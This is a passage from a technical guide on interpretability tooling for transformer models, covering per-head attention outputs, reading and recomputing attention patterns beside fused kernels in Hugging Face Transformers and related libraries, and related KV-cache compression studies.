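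In TransformerBridge, `hook_z` is another name for the hook on the input of the output projection. That hook normally fires when the model calls the projection. The per-head path multiplies by the slices directly and never calls the projection as a module, so `hook_z` would not fire on its own, and an experiment that switches off a head there would run without errors but change nothing. The code for GPT-2-style models therefore fires the hook itself before it computes the per-head results, so that an edit to z affects each result and the layer's output. Anyone who writes their own replacement for `o_proj` has to do the same.

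### Measuring one direction without the full tensor

Most analyses don't need all 4,096 numbers of a per-head result. They need to know how far the head pushed the residual stream along some direction u, for example one that raises the score of a particular next token. Matrix multiplication lets us do this in a cheaper order:

```
r_h · u = (z_h W_O^h) · u = z_h · (W_O^h u)
```

The vector W_O^h u has only d_head entries and doesn't depend on the prompt. We compute it once per head, after which each position costs a dot product of length 128:

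```
a = W @ u                      # [32, 128]
push = (z * a).sum(dim=-1)     # [batch, position, 32]
```

For one Llama head and 1,000 positions, this takes about 650,000 multiplications, while computing the full results first takes 528 million. The output has one number per head and position, so it is 4,096 times smaller than `r`.

Let u = (1, 0, 0, −1) in the small example. For head 0, W_O^0 u is (1, −1), and its dot product with the head's output, (1, 2), is −1. For head 1, W_O^1 u is (1, −2), and its dot product with (3, 1) is +1. These contributions cancel, so the layer's output, (4, 5, 3, 4), has a dot product of 0 with u, and neither head's effect in this direction is visible from the layer's output alone.

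TransformerLens uses this order for individual neurons through the `project_output_onto` argument. `stack_head_results` has no such argument, but the two lines above apply the same order to heads.

Researchers sometimes rank heads by the size of their contributions, which can be computed in a similar way. The squared length of r_h is z_h G z_hᵀ, where G = W_O^h (W_O^h)ᵀ is a 128-by-128 matrix. For head 0 in the example, G has 5 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the squared length is 5 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 13. This matches the sum of the squared entries of r_0, 1 + 4 + 4 + 4.

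We can also go back one step further, to the individual tokens. McCormick (2025), in *Patterns and Messages*, argues that W_O really belongs with the values, and that it's clearer to apply the attention weights after the output step. In that order, the push along u at position i is

```
r_i · u = sum over j of  P_ij (v_j · (W_O^h u))
```

The term in brackets is how much token j would add along u if the head put all its attention weight on j. Computing it requires only the values, which a hook on `v_proj` can read under a fused kernel (in Llama, query head h uses key-value head h // 4). A researcher can therefore compute what a head would copy from each token before recovering the attention pattern.

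If u stands for a next token, the calculation has to account for the model's final norm. Llama divides the last residual vector by its root mean square s, multiplies it entry by entry by learned weights g, and then takes its dot product with the token's unembedding vector w. So u should be the entry-by-entry product of g and w, and each position's result has to be divided by that position's s. For comparing two candidate tokens, w is the difference between their unembedding vectors. The TransformerLens function `tokens_to_residual_directions` returns token directions, but its documentation warns that they mislead unless the norm's weights have been folded in.

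Holding s fixed makes the numbers add up exactly, but removing a head would change s slightly. The numbers measure only a head's direct effect on the prediction, not what later layers do with its output, so a head that works mainly through later heads can score close to zero.

### Models where the split needs care

In every model below, z_h W_O^h is still the right product, at least up to rounding. The models differ in what the projection's input contains or in what happens to its output.

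Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, so the per-head results still sum to the output of `o_proj` but not to what is added to the stream. The norm divides by the root mean square of the summed output, which depends on all the heads. In the example, the output (4, 5, 3, 4) has a root mean square of 4.06, so head 0 contributes 1 / 4.06 = 0.25 to the first entry, leaving out the learned weights. Normalizing head 0 on its own would give 0.55, and contributions computed that way don't add up to the real output.

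The fix is to divide each head's result by the scale from the actual run, then multiply by the norm's weights, which in Gemma 2 and 3 means one plus the stored weight. The results add up exactly to the norm's output for that run, but they don't predict what happens when a head is removed. If head 1 were switched off, the scale would fall to 1.80 and head 0's share would rise from 0.25 to 0.55, even though head 0's result before the norm would be the same. A module's name doesn't show whether this correction applies. Llama and Gemma 2 both have a `post_attention_layernorm`, but Llama's acts on the residual stream just before the next sublayer, after the attention output has been added.

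In BLOOM, an older open model, the attention module takes the residual stream as an extra argument and adds it before returning, so the heads' contributions and the bias don't sum to the module's output. Comparing their sum with the projection layer's output avoids this problem.

Some newer models multiply z by a gate, entry by entry, before the output projection. Qwen3-Next does this with values between 0 and 1 that it computes from the layer's input. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.attention* lists gate settings too, so more models will probably have one. If a head's gate is near zero, the head writes almost nothing, even when it attends strongly to a token. In these models, a hook on `o_proj` captures z after the gate. This is the right tensor for measuring a head's contribution, because the projection multiplies it, but it can't be used to check a recomputed pattern, since the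 pattern-weighted average of the values gives z before the gate.

**Latent attention.** DeepSeek-V3 compresses keys and values into a short shared vector. In each head, queries and keys have width 192, while values and the head's output have width 128. With 128 heads, the output projection takes in 16,384 numbers, while the residual stream has 7,168. The common shortcut of dividing the residual stream's width by the number of heads gives 56, which is the wrong head width. The procedure above divides the captured tensor's width by the number of heads, which correctly gives 128.

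The bitsandbytes library, which many people use to fit large models on small GPUs, packs two 4-bit weights into each byte and stores the result as a single long column, so there are no rows or columns to slice by head. Even HookedTransformer doesn't handle this case. With 4-bit weights and `use_attn_result` on, `hook_result` receives the projection of all heads together, and the later sum over heads should fail because the tensor has no head axis. The project's coverage report shows that its tests never run that branch.

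One solution is to unpack the matrix with the library's `dequantize_4bit` function and slice the result. Slicing the original 16-bit weights instead would describe a slightly different model from the one that ran. The other solution is to let the layer do the work, by giving it an input in which every head but one is zero:

```
def head_result(o_proj, z, h):        # z: [batch, position, H, d], in the model's own precision
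    only_h = torch.zeros_like(z)
    only_h[:, :, h] = z[:, :, h]
    out = o_proj(only_h.flatten(-2))
    return out if o_proj.bias is None else out - o_proj.bias
```

This is slower because it runs the full projection once for each head, but it doesn't depend on how the layer stores its weights. It works for both GPT-2's `Conv1D` and layers with a fine-tuning adapter, where slicing the stored weight alone would miss the adapter's contribution. It is only approximate in layers that also round their inputs to 8 bits or fewer, because the rounding of one head's entries can depend on the size of the other heads' entries.

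## Switching to eager attention to read the full pattern

The head outputs show what each head wrote to the residual stream, but not which tokens it drew on. The most direct way to find out is to replace the fused kernel with eager attention, which computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum as separate steps in Python. The full pattern is then an ordinary tensor. Eager attention uses the memory that a fused kernel saves, and its forward pass rounds slightly differently from the one the model normally runs.

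### Requesting the pattern in Transformers

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, `attn_implementation` selects the attention function and `output_attentions` asks for the weights:

```
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B",
    dtype=torch.bfloat16,
    attn_implementation="eager",
)
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(tokens, output_attentions=True)

assert out.attentions and out.attentions[5] is not None
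P = out.attentions[5][0, 13]      # layer 5, first prompt, head 13: [query, key]
```

According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, `attentions` is a tuple of post-softmax attention weights, with one tensor per layer. Each tensor has the shape [batch, head, query, key]. For Llama-3.1-8B, the head axis has 32 entries because the eager code copies each key-value head for the four query heads that share it, so the head indices need no conversion.

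The eager code computes the softmax in 32-bit precision, then rounds the weights to the model's precision before multiplying them by the values. So the returned pattern contains the exact weights the run used, but its rows may not sum to exactly 1. For example, the weights for scores of 2, 1 and 0 sum to 0.999 after rounding to bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Llama uses.

Hugging Face documents a method, `model.set_attn_implementation("eager")`, that switches a loaded model to eager attention without reloading it. This is useful for studying text that the model wrote itself. The researcher can generate the text with SDPA, switch to eager, and run the finished text through the model once. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so this single pass gives the same pattern as the generation did, up to rounding. Requesting attentions during generation also works, but it returns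 a separate set of tensors for every new token.

`output_attentions` keeps the patterns of all layers until the forward pass ends, which for Llama-3.1-8B comes to about 2 GB for a 1,000-token prompt. A hook can keep just one. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains that the library itself collects the weights with forward hooks, which take the second output of each attention module. We can attach the same kind of hook to a single layer and leave the flag off:

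```
saved = {}
def save(module, args, output):
    saved["P"] = output[1].cpu()

handle = model.model.layers[5].self_attn.register_forward_hook(save)
```

Each of the other layers frees its pattern once it has finished with it.

### What happens when the model is still using a fused kernel

If someone requests attentions while the model uses SDPA, the current code logs a warning that SDPA doesn't support the option and recommends `eager`. The attention function then returns `None` instead of the weights, as does the function for FlashAttention. The forward pass still finishes and the logits are fine, but `out.attentions` contains no weights. The warning appears only once per session, so someone who reruns a notebook cell won't see it again. The assertion in the first code block is more reliable because it catches `None`, an empty tuple, and a tuple of `None`s.

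Setting `output_attentions` in the model's configuration rather than in the call can raise a `ValueError` if the model uses SDPA.

Older tutorials describe different behavior. When SDPA became the default in late 2023, Transformers responded to a request for attention weights by printing a warning and falling back to eager attention, so the caller still got the weights. The fallback caused problems, including a masking error that Transformers' *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* repaired. The fallback was still there in January 2025, when gante (2025) proposed a change to its log messages in *automatic compilation fixes* and then withdrew it. The version 5 code no longer includes the fallback. The new behavior seems better for research, because asking for the weights no longer changes which attention code runs. But a script from 2024 that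 doesn't explicitly set `eager` may now collect no weights.

Attention weights can be missing for reasons other than a fused kernel. Transformers version 5 at first returned `None` for the attentions of CLIP, an image and text model, whenever a user called its vision or text part directly. According to the library's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned*, the code didn't pass the collected weights on to the final output. Custom attention classes can cause the same symptom. The library's hooks match only the exact class that the model's author declared, so they never fire if a user swaps in another class. `from_pretrained` updates the declaration for any registered replacement, but someone who builds the model directly has to call `patch_output_recorders(model)`, as Hugging Face notes.

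The library also changes quickly, so anyone who publishes attention patterns should record the version they used. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0 on October 29, ten minor versions after 5.12, the version covered by the documentation for the attention settings.

### Getting the scores as well

Transformers returns post-softmax weights. Each weight is exp(S_ij − LSE_i), so the pattern is enough to work out how much higher one key scored than another for the same query. Comparing scores between queries, or splitting a score into pairs of features as Kamath and colleagues did, requires the pre-softmax scores.

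The attention interface, a registry of attention functions in Transformers, offers a clean way to get it. The user writes a function, registers it under a name and selects that name like any other implementation. Here is one for Llama that does what the eager code does and also saves the scores:

```
from transformers import AttentionInterface, AttentionMaskInterface
from transformers.masking_utils import eager_mask
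from transformers.models.llama.modeling_llama import repeat_kv

def recording_attention(module, query, key, value, attention_mask,
                        scaling, store=None, **kwargs):
    k = repeat_kv(key, module.num_key_value_groups)
    v = repeat_kv(value, module.num_key_value_groups)
    S = (query @ k.transpose(2, 3)) * scaling + attention_mask
    P = torch.softmax(S, dim=-1, dtype=torch.float32).to(query.dtype)
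    if store is not None and module.layer_idx in store:
        store[module.layer_idx] = (S.cpu(), P.cpu())
    z = (P @ v).transpose(1, 2).contiguous()
    return z, P

AttentionInterface.register("recording", recording_attention)
AttentionMaskInterface.register("recording", eager_mask)
model.set_attn_implementation("recording")

store = {5: None, 20: None}       # the layers to record
with torch.no_grad():
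    model(tokens, store=store)
```

The queries and keys are already rotated when the function receives them, so it doesn't need to apply position embeddings. Models that support the interface also pass extra keyword arguments to the attention function, which is how it receives `store`. The function leaves out dropout, which has no effect outside training.

The second `register` call is easy to forget, but Hugging Face warns that if no mask function has the same name as the attention function, Transformers skips building the mask and passes `None`. The code above would then raise an error when it tries to add `None` to a tensor. The library's own eager function skips the addition when the mask is `None`, so a copy of it would let every token attend to later tokens without raising an error.

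Registering the wrong mask function is worse because it may not raise an error. The documentation's example registers `sdpa_mask`, which is right for that example because it calls SDPA. For a plain unpadded prompt, this function can return no mask, because the SDPA kernel applies the causal rule itself. Otherwise it returns a boolean mask, in which `True` means "may attend". PyTorch treats `True` as 1 in an addition, so the recording function would raise the allowed scores by 1 and exclude nothing. Suppose a query has scores of 2 and 1 for the two tokens it may attend to, and 0 for a later token. The correct weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0. With the boolean mask, the scores become 3, 2 and 0, and the weights become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, which would look nearly normal in a heatmap.

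The saved scores also contain the mask. Transformers fills its eager mask with the most negative number the format can hold, about −3.4 × 10³⁸ in bfloat16, rather than minus infinity. The softmax gives 0 either way, but anyone who averages or plots the raw scores has to leave those entries out. In batches with padding on the left, a padding token has no key it is allowed to attend to, so all its scores round to the same huge negative number and the softmax spreads its weight evenly over the whole row, including later tokens. Those rows are meaningless and should be dropped.

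A recording function written for one model can be wrong for another without raising an error. Gemma 2, for example, limits its scores before the softmax by replacing each score s with c · tanh(s / c), where c is 50, so a score of 100 becomes 48.2. The model passes c to the attention function as the `softcap` argument, which the function above would accept through `**kwargs` and ignore. The safest method is to copy `eager_attention_forward` from the model's own file in Transformers and add only the lines that save tensors.

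In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, each head has an attention sink, a learned number that enters the softmax as an additional score but has no value vector, so a head can reduce its output by putting weight on the sink. The eager code appends the sink to each row, applies the softmax and then drops the sink's column. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the sink is 1, the tokens get weights of 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07, which sum to 0.80. The model used these weights, so rescaling them to sum to 1 would overstate how much the head read from each token. The Llama function above would ignore the sink and return 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

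### Switching only some layers

Most experiments concern a few layers, and running eager attention in the others wastes time and memory. It also adds rounding differences from the original model. If every layer is eager, the input to layer 20 has already passed through 20 layers that round differently. Switching only layer 20 to eager attention leaves its input the same as in the normal run, because the earlier layers still use the same fused kernel.

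A user can choose a separate attention function for each part of a multimodal model, for example `{"vision_config": "sdpa", "text_config": "eager"}`. Any part missing from the dictionary uses SDPA. The documented settings don't go down to single layers, so `"eager"` here applies to every layer of the text part.

Switching a single layer to eager attention can silently disable causal masking in that layer. *Write Once, Run Everywhere with PyTorch Transformers* (Cuenca, 2026) shows that each attention module looks up its function at run time, using the name in `self.config._attn_implementation`. Layer 5 can therefore be switched alone by giving it its own copy of the configuration, which the layers otherwise share, and setting the name to `eager` there. But the model builds its mask before the first layer runs, in a format chosen from the main configuration. If that configuration specifies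 SDPA and the prompt is unpadded, the model creates no mask, so layer 5 runs eager attention without the causal rule and every token attends to the tokens after it.

The reverse arrangement works. If the main configuration is set to `eager` and the layers that don't need inspecting get copies of it that select `sdpa`, every layer receives a floating-point mask, which both attention functions accept. However, this relies on a private field that a future release could rename.

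A registered function can make the same choice without touching the configuration, since it receives the module and can read the layer's number:

```
from transformers.integrations.sdpa_attention import sdpa_attention_forward

def mixed_attention(module, query, key, value, attention_mask,
                    store=None, **kwargs):
    if store is not None and module.layer_idx in store:
        return recording_attention(module, query, key, value,
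                                   attention_mask, store=store, **kwargs)
    return sdpa_attention_forward(module, query, key, value,
                                  attention_mask, **kwargs)

AttentionInterface.register("mixed", mixed_attention)
AttentionMaskInterface.register("mixed", eager_mask)
```

This is correct for padded batches too, but the other layers probably won't run FlashAttention. SDPA's FlashAttention backend doesn't accept an explicit mask, so SDPA picks a different kernel. Replacing `attention_mask` with `None` in the last call lets SDPA use FlashAttention and apply the causal rule itself. This is safe only for an unpadded prompt processed in one pass. The model also can't have a sliding window (a rule that limits attention to the most recent tokens), because the window is part of the omitted mask.

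With `mixed`, it's better to read `store` than `out.attentions`. The SDPA layers return no attention weights, so an entry's position in that tuple may not match its layer number.

### TransformerBridge, nnterp and HookedTransformer

Three existing tools do this work for the researcher. They all run unfused attention, but they get at the tensors in different ways.

TransformerBridge loads the Hugging Face model and forces `eager`, so that hooks can capture the scores and the pattern. Forcing eager isn't enough to give it both, because Hugging Face's attention module returns only the post-softmax weights. That is why the bridge reimplements attention for models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama. The hooks `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k` give the queries and keys after rotation, `hook_attn_scores` fires just before the softmax, and `hook_pattern` just after it:

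```
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", dtype=torch.bfloat16)
names = ["blocks.5.attn.hook_attn_scores", "blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"]
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(prompt, names_filter=names)
```

Without the `dtype` argument, the bridge loads the weights in 32-bit precision, which takes about 32 GB for this model. The bridge also prepends a beginning-of-sequence token to strings by default, even for models trained without one, because heads tend to rest their attention on position 0. A GPT-2 pattern can therefore have one more row and column than the pattern for the same string in Transformers. TransformerLens advises passing `prepend_bos=False` for a fragment of a longer prompt, and attributes most off-by-one errors to this setting.

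Because the bridge re-executes attention, its scores are right only if it reproduces every step of the model's attention. TransformerLens lists rotation, grouped-query attention, norms on the queries and keys, sliding windows and softcapping. For architectures with more unusual attention, the `maintain_native_attention` option keeps Hugging Face's own code. This keeps the output faithful to the original, but the bridge loses its step-by-step hooks, so pre-softmax scores may not be available.

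nnterp leaves Hugging Face's code in place and reads a local variable from inside it. It is a thin layer on top of NNsight, a library that runs a researcher's code in the middle of a model's forward pass. NNsight's source tracing can reach intermediate variables in a function, which ordinary hooks can't. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, uses this to offer the same accessor for many models. The user has to request it at load time, because it requires eager attention:

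```
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

model = StandardizedTransformer("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B",
                                enable_attention_probs=True)
with model.trace(prompt):
    P = model.attention_probabilities[5].save()
```

The accessor covers the pattern but not the scores. In principle the same tracing can reach the scores, since they are also an intermediate result in that function, but the researcher would have to find the line that computes them. Calling `print_source()` on the accessor displays the surrounding code.

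Dumas acknowledges that the method depends closely on the implementation and may break when Hugging Face renames the variable. Of the 26 model classes that the paper lists as tested, four didn't yet support attention probabilities in November 2025, including the one for gpt-oss. To catch breakage early, nnterp runs checks whenever it loads a model, including a check that each row of attention probabilities sums to 1. The rows in gpt-oss don't sum to 1 because of its sinks, which may be part of why it was harder to support.

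Code that avoids source tracing can break as well. In version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen began to return a tensor instead of a tuple. Much existing code used `output[0]` to get the tensor out of the tuple, but on a tensor the same expression returns the first prompt in the batch, with no error. According to Dumas, this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and nnterp's checks caught it on the first day. The one-layer hook earlier in this section, which reads `output[1]`, would have the same problem if attention modules ever began to return a tensor, so the shape of what it saves is worth checking.

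nnterp can also change the pattern, and the example in nnterp's *Advanced Features* needs a correction before anyone copies it. It sets every query's weight on the first token to zero and then divides each row by its sum. But the first token can attend only to itself, so its row sums to zero and the division gives NaN, the floating-point code for an undefined result. From the next layer on, every later token computes a score with that position, and all the logits become NaN. Leaving the first query's row alone avoids this.

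HookedTransformer always computes attention in separate steps, with hooks on the scores and the pattern, so there is no fused kernel to turn off. By default it also rewrites the weights, for instance by folding the norm's weights into the layers that follow. Such changes can alter the per-head results, as the earlier bias example showed, but in exact arithmetic they leave the scores and the pattern the same. The larger drawback is that someone has to reimplement each new architecture by hand, and Dumas points out that this can introduce subtle differences from the original model.

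| Route | Scores | Pattern | Models covered | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `output_attentions` with `eager` | No | Yes | Models with an eager function in Transformers | No weights if a fused kernel is still on |
| Registered attention function | Yes | Yes | Models that use the attention interface | Wrong mask, or an ignored argument such as `softcap` |
| TransformerBridge | Yes, unless it keeps native attention | Yes | Architectures with an adapter | Its version of attention lacks a step that the model has |
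| nnterp | No ready-made accessor | Yes | 22 of 26 tested model classes in November 2025 | Hugging Face renames a variable |
| HookedTransformer | Yes | Yes | Architectures rewritten by hand | The rewritten model differs from the original |

For a newly released model, the first two routes will usually work before the others do. According to Cuenca, a model's author writes eager attention once and the registry supplies the other kernels, so the eager function normally arrives with the model. The bridge and HookedTransformer work only after someone adds the architecture, and nnterp only after someone locates the variable. When comparing the bridge's output with the original model's, the original should also be loaded with `eager`. TransformerLens reports differences of about 0.001 against the default SDPA, which come from the kernels and not from a fault in the bridge.

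## Recomputing selected attention weights beside the fused kernel

A fused kernel's inputs stay in main memory and fully determine the attention pattern. A researcher can therefore run the model as usual, save the queries and keys, and compute the wanted part of the pattern afterwards. Unlike switching to eager attention, this leaves the model's output exactly as it was. It also takes little compute when the researcher needs only a small part of the pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, computing one row of one head's pattern over 1,000 tokens takes 128,000 multiplications, a thousandth of the number needed for the head's full pattern.

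No hook can read attention weights from a fused kernel, but several teams recomputed them beside one in 2026. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) therefore overstate the problem in *Expected Attention* when they argue that FlashAttention puts even past attention weights out of reach, and they themselves use two attention-based methods as baselines. They count the supposed lack of access against methods that save memory by keeping only the tokens that earlier queries attended to.

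### Saving the queries and keys

In Transformers, the easiest place to save them is the attention function, which receives the rotated queries and keys. This version saves them and passes everything on to the library's usual SDPA function:

```
from transformers import AttentionInterface, AttentionMaskInterface
from transformers.masking_utils import sdpa_mask
from transformers.integrations.sdpa_attention import sdpa_attention_forward

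def tapped_sdpa(module, query, key, value, attention_mask,
                store=None, **kwargs):
    if store is not None and module.layer_idx in store:
        store[module.layer_idx] = (query.detach(), key.detach())
    return sdpa_attention_forward(module, query, key, value,
                                  attention_mask, **kwargs)

AttentionInterface.register("tapped", tapped_sdpa)
AttentionMaskInterface.register("tapped", sdpa_mask)
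model.set_attn_implementation("tapped")
```

Here `sdpa_mask` is the right mask function because SDPA still computes the attention. The kernel's inputs are unchanged, so PyTorch should select the same kernel as before.

After a run with `store={5: None}`, this function computes any rows of any head in layer 5:

```
def pattern_rows(q, k, head, rows, scale):
    group = q.shape[1] // k.shape[1]          # 4 in Llama-3.1-8B
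    Q = q[0, head, rows].float()              # [rows, 128]
    K = k[0, head // group].float()           # [keys, 128]
    S = Q @ K.T * scale
    later = torch.arange(len(K), device=K.device) > rows[:, None]
    S = S.masked_fill(later, float("-inf"))
    LSE = S.logsumexp(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    return S, torch.exp(S - LSE)

q, k = store[5]
rows = torch.tensor([998, 999], device=q.device)
S, P = pattern_rows(q, k, 13, rows, model.model.layers[5].self_attn.scaling)
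```

The function builds its own causal mask, which is correct for an unpadded prompt that the model processes in one pass. It converts the inputs to 32-bit precision because a bfloat16 score between 16 and 32 can be off by up to 0.06, which changes the weight by about 6%.

Someone who wants every row can loop over heads. In the PyTorch forum thread *Retrieving Attention Weights from scaled_dot_product_attention*, a user multiplied the queries and keys of all heads at once and ran out of memory. The user was advised to go head by head, lower the precision, and normalize in place by subtracting the log-sum-exp from the scores and exponentiating. Lower precision brings back the rounding problem, so it's the last option to try.

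### Starting from the layer's input

If a model doesn't use the attention interface, a hook can save the attention module's input, and the researcher then repeats every step between that input and the softmax. Leaving out a step usually raises no error.

| Step | What to match |
|---|---|
| Projection | The bias, if there is one, as in Qwen2 |
| Query-key norm | Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalize each head separately, before the rotation |
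| Rotation | Each token's real position, which differs from its row number in a left-padded batch |
| Key sharing | Query head h uses key head h // 4 in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Scale | Gemma 2 27B divides by √144, although its heads have width 128 |
| Soft cap | Gemma 2 limits scores after scaling and before the mask |
| Mask | The causal rule, padding and any sliding window |

Published formulas often cover only some of these steps. Devoto and colleagues write a query as the rotated product of W_Q and the hidden state, which is correct for Llama. But they also test Qwen3 and Gemma 3, for which this formula would leave out the norm. As with the output projection, calling the model's own submodules, such as `q_proj` and `q_norm`, is safer than multiplying by their weights.

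Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, used this longer procedure on π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They wanted to identify the object the arm was about to reach for, so that a safety filter could treat all other objects as obstacles. Hooks saved the inputs to the attention modules. After the model returned its actions, the code recomputed the attention weights of one head (layer 12, head 3), using queries from the action tokens and keys from the image patches of one camera.

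In π0.5, image and action tokens go through separate stacks of layers, so the queries and keys come from different projection weights. The rotation has to use each token's position in the combined sequence. Numbering the tokens of each stack from zero would change the distance between every query and key, and therefore the scores.

Reading the head took an average of 0.8 milliseconds per model query over 200 control steps, compared with 243 milliseconds for the model itself. In simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the arm hit something in 27% of episodes on average, compared with 71% for a filter that fixed the obstacles' positions at the start. The new filter also tracked the obstacles as they moved, so that comparison provides little information about the attention head.

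In a separate, more informative test, Park and colleagues recorded the head in 80 episodes without using it for control. Early attention on the target object separated the 44 successes from the 36 failures with an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. Early attention on the place where the object had to go, which didn't matter yet, had an AUC of 0.55, close to chance.

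### A few rows from every head

During generation, a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache. In Llama, the cached keys are already rotated, so a researcher needs to save only the queries.

*Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (Hwang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the attention rows of the last four positions in every layer and head to choose the cache entries whose removal would least affect the model's predictions. Each layer then stores H × |T| × S weights, where H is the number of heads, |T| the number of query positions and S the number of cached tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B with 8,192 tokens, that is about 1 million weights per layer, instead of 2.1 billion for all query positions.

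Four rows were enough for their purpose. With three quarters of the cache removed, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.4 on a long-context benchmark when the method used one row, 73.8 with four and 73.5 with eight. The compression step took 1.68 seconds per example on an A100, but most of that time was probably spent comparing candidates for deletion. SnapKV, a simpler method that also uses attention from the end of the prompt, took 0.24 seconds.

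Hwang and colleagues also tested how well attention weights predict a token's influence. They deleted many sets of cache entries and measured how much each deletion changed the model's predictions. SnapKV's attention score for the deleted entries had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the size of the change. Their own estimate, which combines the weights with the values, the output projection and the final norm, had a correlation of 0.77. Even an exactly recomputed attention weight is therefore a rough guide to a token's influence.

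### Single weights from the log-sum-exp

`pattern_rows` scores every key that a query can attend to, so it can compute the normalizing sum itself. Reading only some entries of a row is harder, since each weight depends on all the scores in the row. But the fused kernel has already computed the sum, and some kernels return its logarithm, the LSE. The recovery formula follows from the definitions:

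```
P_ij       = exp(S_ij) / (sum over j' of exp(S_ij'))
exp(LSE_i) = sum over j' of exp(S_ij')

P_ij = exp(S_ij) / exp(LSE_i) = exp(S_ij - LSE_i)
```

In the earlier example with four keys, the scores were 1, 2, 3 and 0, and the LSE was 3.440. The weight on the second key is exp(2 − 3.440) = 0.237, which matches the ordinary softmax. We needed only that key's score and the LSE.

This is most useful for reading a column of the pattern, such as how strongly every token in a prompt attends to the first one. For 1,000 tokens, the column takes 1,000 dot products per head if we have the LSE. Without it, we would have to compute all 500,500 scores that the causal mask allows.

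As Seeger, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning how to Forget*, the LSE is available from FlexAttention, a PyTorch function that builds a fused kernel from masking and scoring rules written by the user:

```
from torch.nn.attention.flex_attention import (
    flex_attention, create_block_mask, AuxRequest)

T = k.shape[2]
mask = create_block_mask(lambda b, h, i, j: i >= j, None, None, T, T)
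flex = torch.compile(flex_attention)
_, aux = flex(q, k, k, block_mask=mask, scale=scale, enable_gqa=True,
              return_aux=AuxRequest(lse=True))

s = q[0, 13].float() @ k[0, 3, 0].float() * scale     # head 13, first token
column = torch.exp(s - aux.lse[0, 13])                # [1000]
```

The call passes the keys a second time in place of the values, because the values don't affect the LSE. Without `torch.compile`, FlexAttention runs unfused and materializes the scores.

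Before using an LSE from another kernel, it's worth checking it against one fully computed row. Some kernels work in powers of 2 and may return a base-2 logarithm, which in the example would be 4.963. Using that value directly would give a weight of 0.052 instead of 0.237. In models with attention sinks, such as gpt-oss, the LSE also has to include the sink, or the weights will be too large.

*ActKV* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applies the recovery formula inside a model server. It shrinks the KV cache of AI agents by keeping the entries the model attends to when it writes an action, such as a click or a search. Servers like vLLM store cached keys in small blocks scattered across memory. The server's attention kernel can read these blocks in place, but ordinary attention code would first have to copy them into contiguous memory.

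Wang and colleagues wrote a kernel in Triton, a language for GPU programs, that handles each block separately. It loads the block's keys, computes their scores for the current query, subtracts the LSE and exponentiates. Because the LSE covers the whole row, each block's weights can be normalized without loading the other blocks. Their equations leave out the division by √d_head. Copying them literally with a normal LSE, which is computed from scaled scores, would turn the score of 2 into 22.6 and give a weight of about 200 million, so the error would be easy to notice.

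The kernel outputs only a summary of the attention pattern. It takes the largest weight among the query heads that share a key head, then averages over the tokens of the action. If the result is high, we can't tell which query head was responsible. A researcher who wanted separate heads would have to remove both steps.

The new kernels were on average 10.4 times as fast as an earlier method that copies the keys into a separate workspace, ranging from 3.2 to 25.5 times across settings. The timings also include removing entries from the cache, so they don't show how much time the LSE alone saves.

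### Why a softmax over some of the keys gives different weights

Skipping the LSE and applying a softmax to only the scores of the keys of interest gives the wrong weights. For the first two keys in the example, it gives 0.269 and 0.731, while the model's weights are 0.087 and 0.237.

For a subset A of the keys, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the full sum shows what happened:

```
softmax over A only = P_ij / m_i,   where m_i = sum over j in A of P_ij
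```

The number m_i is the share of query i's attention weight that falls on the subset, here 0.324. A subset softmax divides each weight in the subset by m_i. This preserves the ratios between keys within one query, but the weights are no longer comparable across queries, heads or prompts, because m_i varies. A query with scores of 1, 2, 9 and 0 puts only 0.1% of its weight on the first two keys, yet the subset softmax again returns 0.269 and 0.731.

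Park and colleagues normalized this way. According to their appendix, the softmax covers only the image patches of the selected camera, not the instruction or any other tokens. This doesn't change which image patch a query attends to most. But their filter adds up attention over several frames and accepts a target only if its lead over the next object exceeds a fixed threshold. With this normalization, a frame in which the head gives the image 1% of its weight counts as much as one in which it gives the image 90%.

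The filter may still work well, since Park and colleagues chose its settings and tested it with these same numbers. But the AUC of 0.89 reflects how the head divided its attention within the image, not how much it attended to the target overall. Scoring every key that the action tokens could attend to would have given the model's own weights, probably in little more than the 0.8 milliseconds.

A subset softmax is the right calculation when the question is what a head would do if the other keys were gone. Hwang and colleagues use it for that, since a model with a smaller cache normalizes over whatever remains. If a key with weight a and value v disappears, a head output of z changes by

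```
change in z = a (z - v) / (1 - a)
```

In the example, the values were 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the output was 26.21. Removing the third key, which has weight 0.644, changes the output by 0.644 × (26.21 − 30) / 0.356 = −6.86, bringing it to 19.35. The formula holds the layer's queries, keys and values fixed. Hwang and colleagues also reject any deletion that would leave a head with less than 0.0001 of its weight, because dividing by such a small number is unstable.

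### Adding up the attention each token receives

Answering some questions, such as which tokens receive the most attention, requires only the sum of each column of the attention pattern. Seeger and colleagues need these sums for H2O, a rule that deletes the cache entries that have received the least attention so far. They point out that none of the fast kernels they know of returns the sums, although they take up less space than the head outputs.

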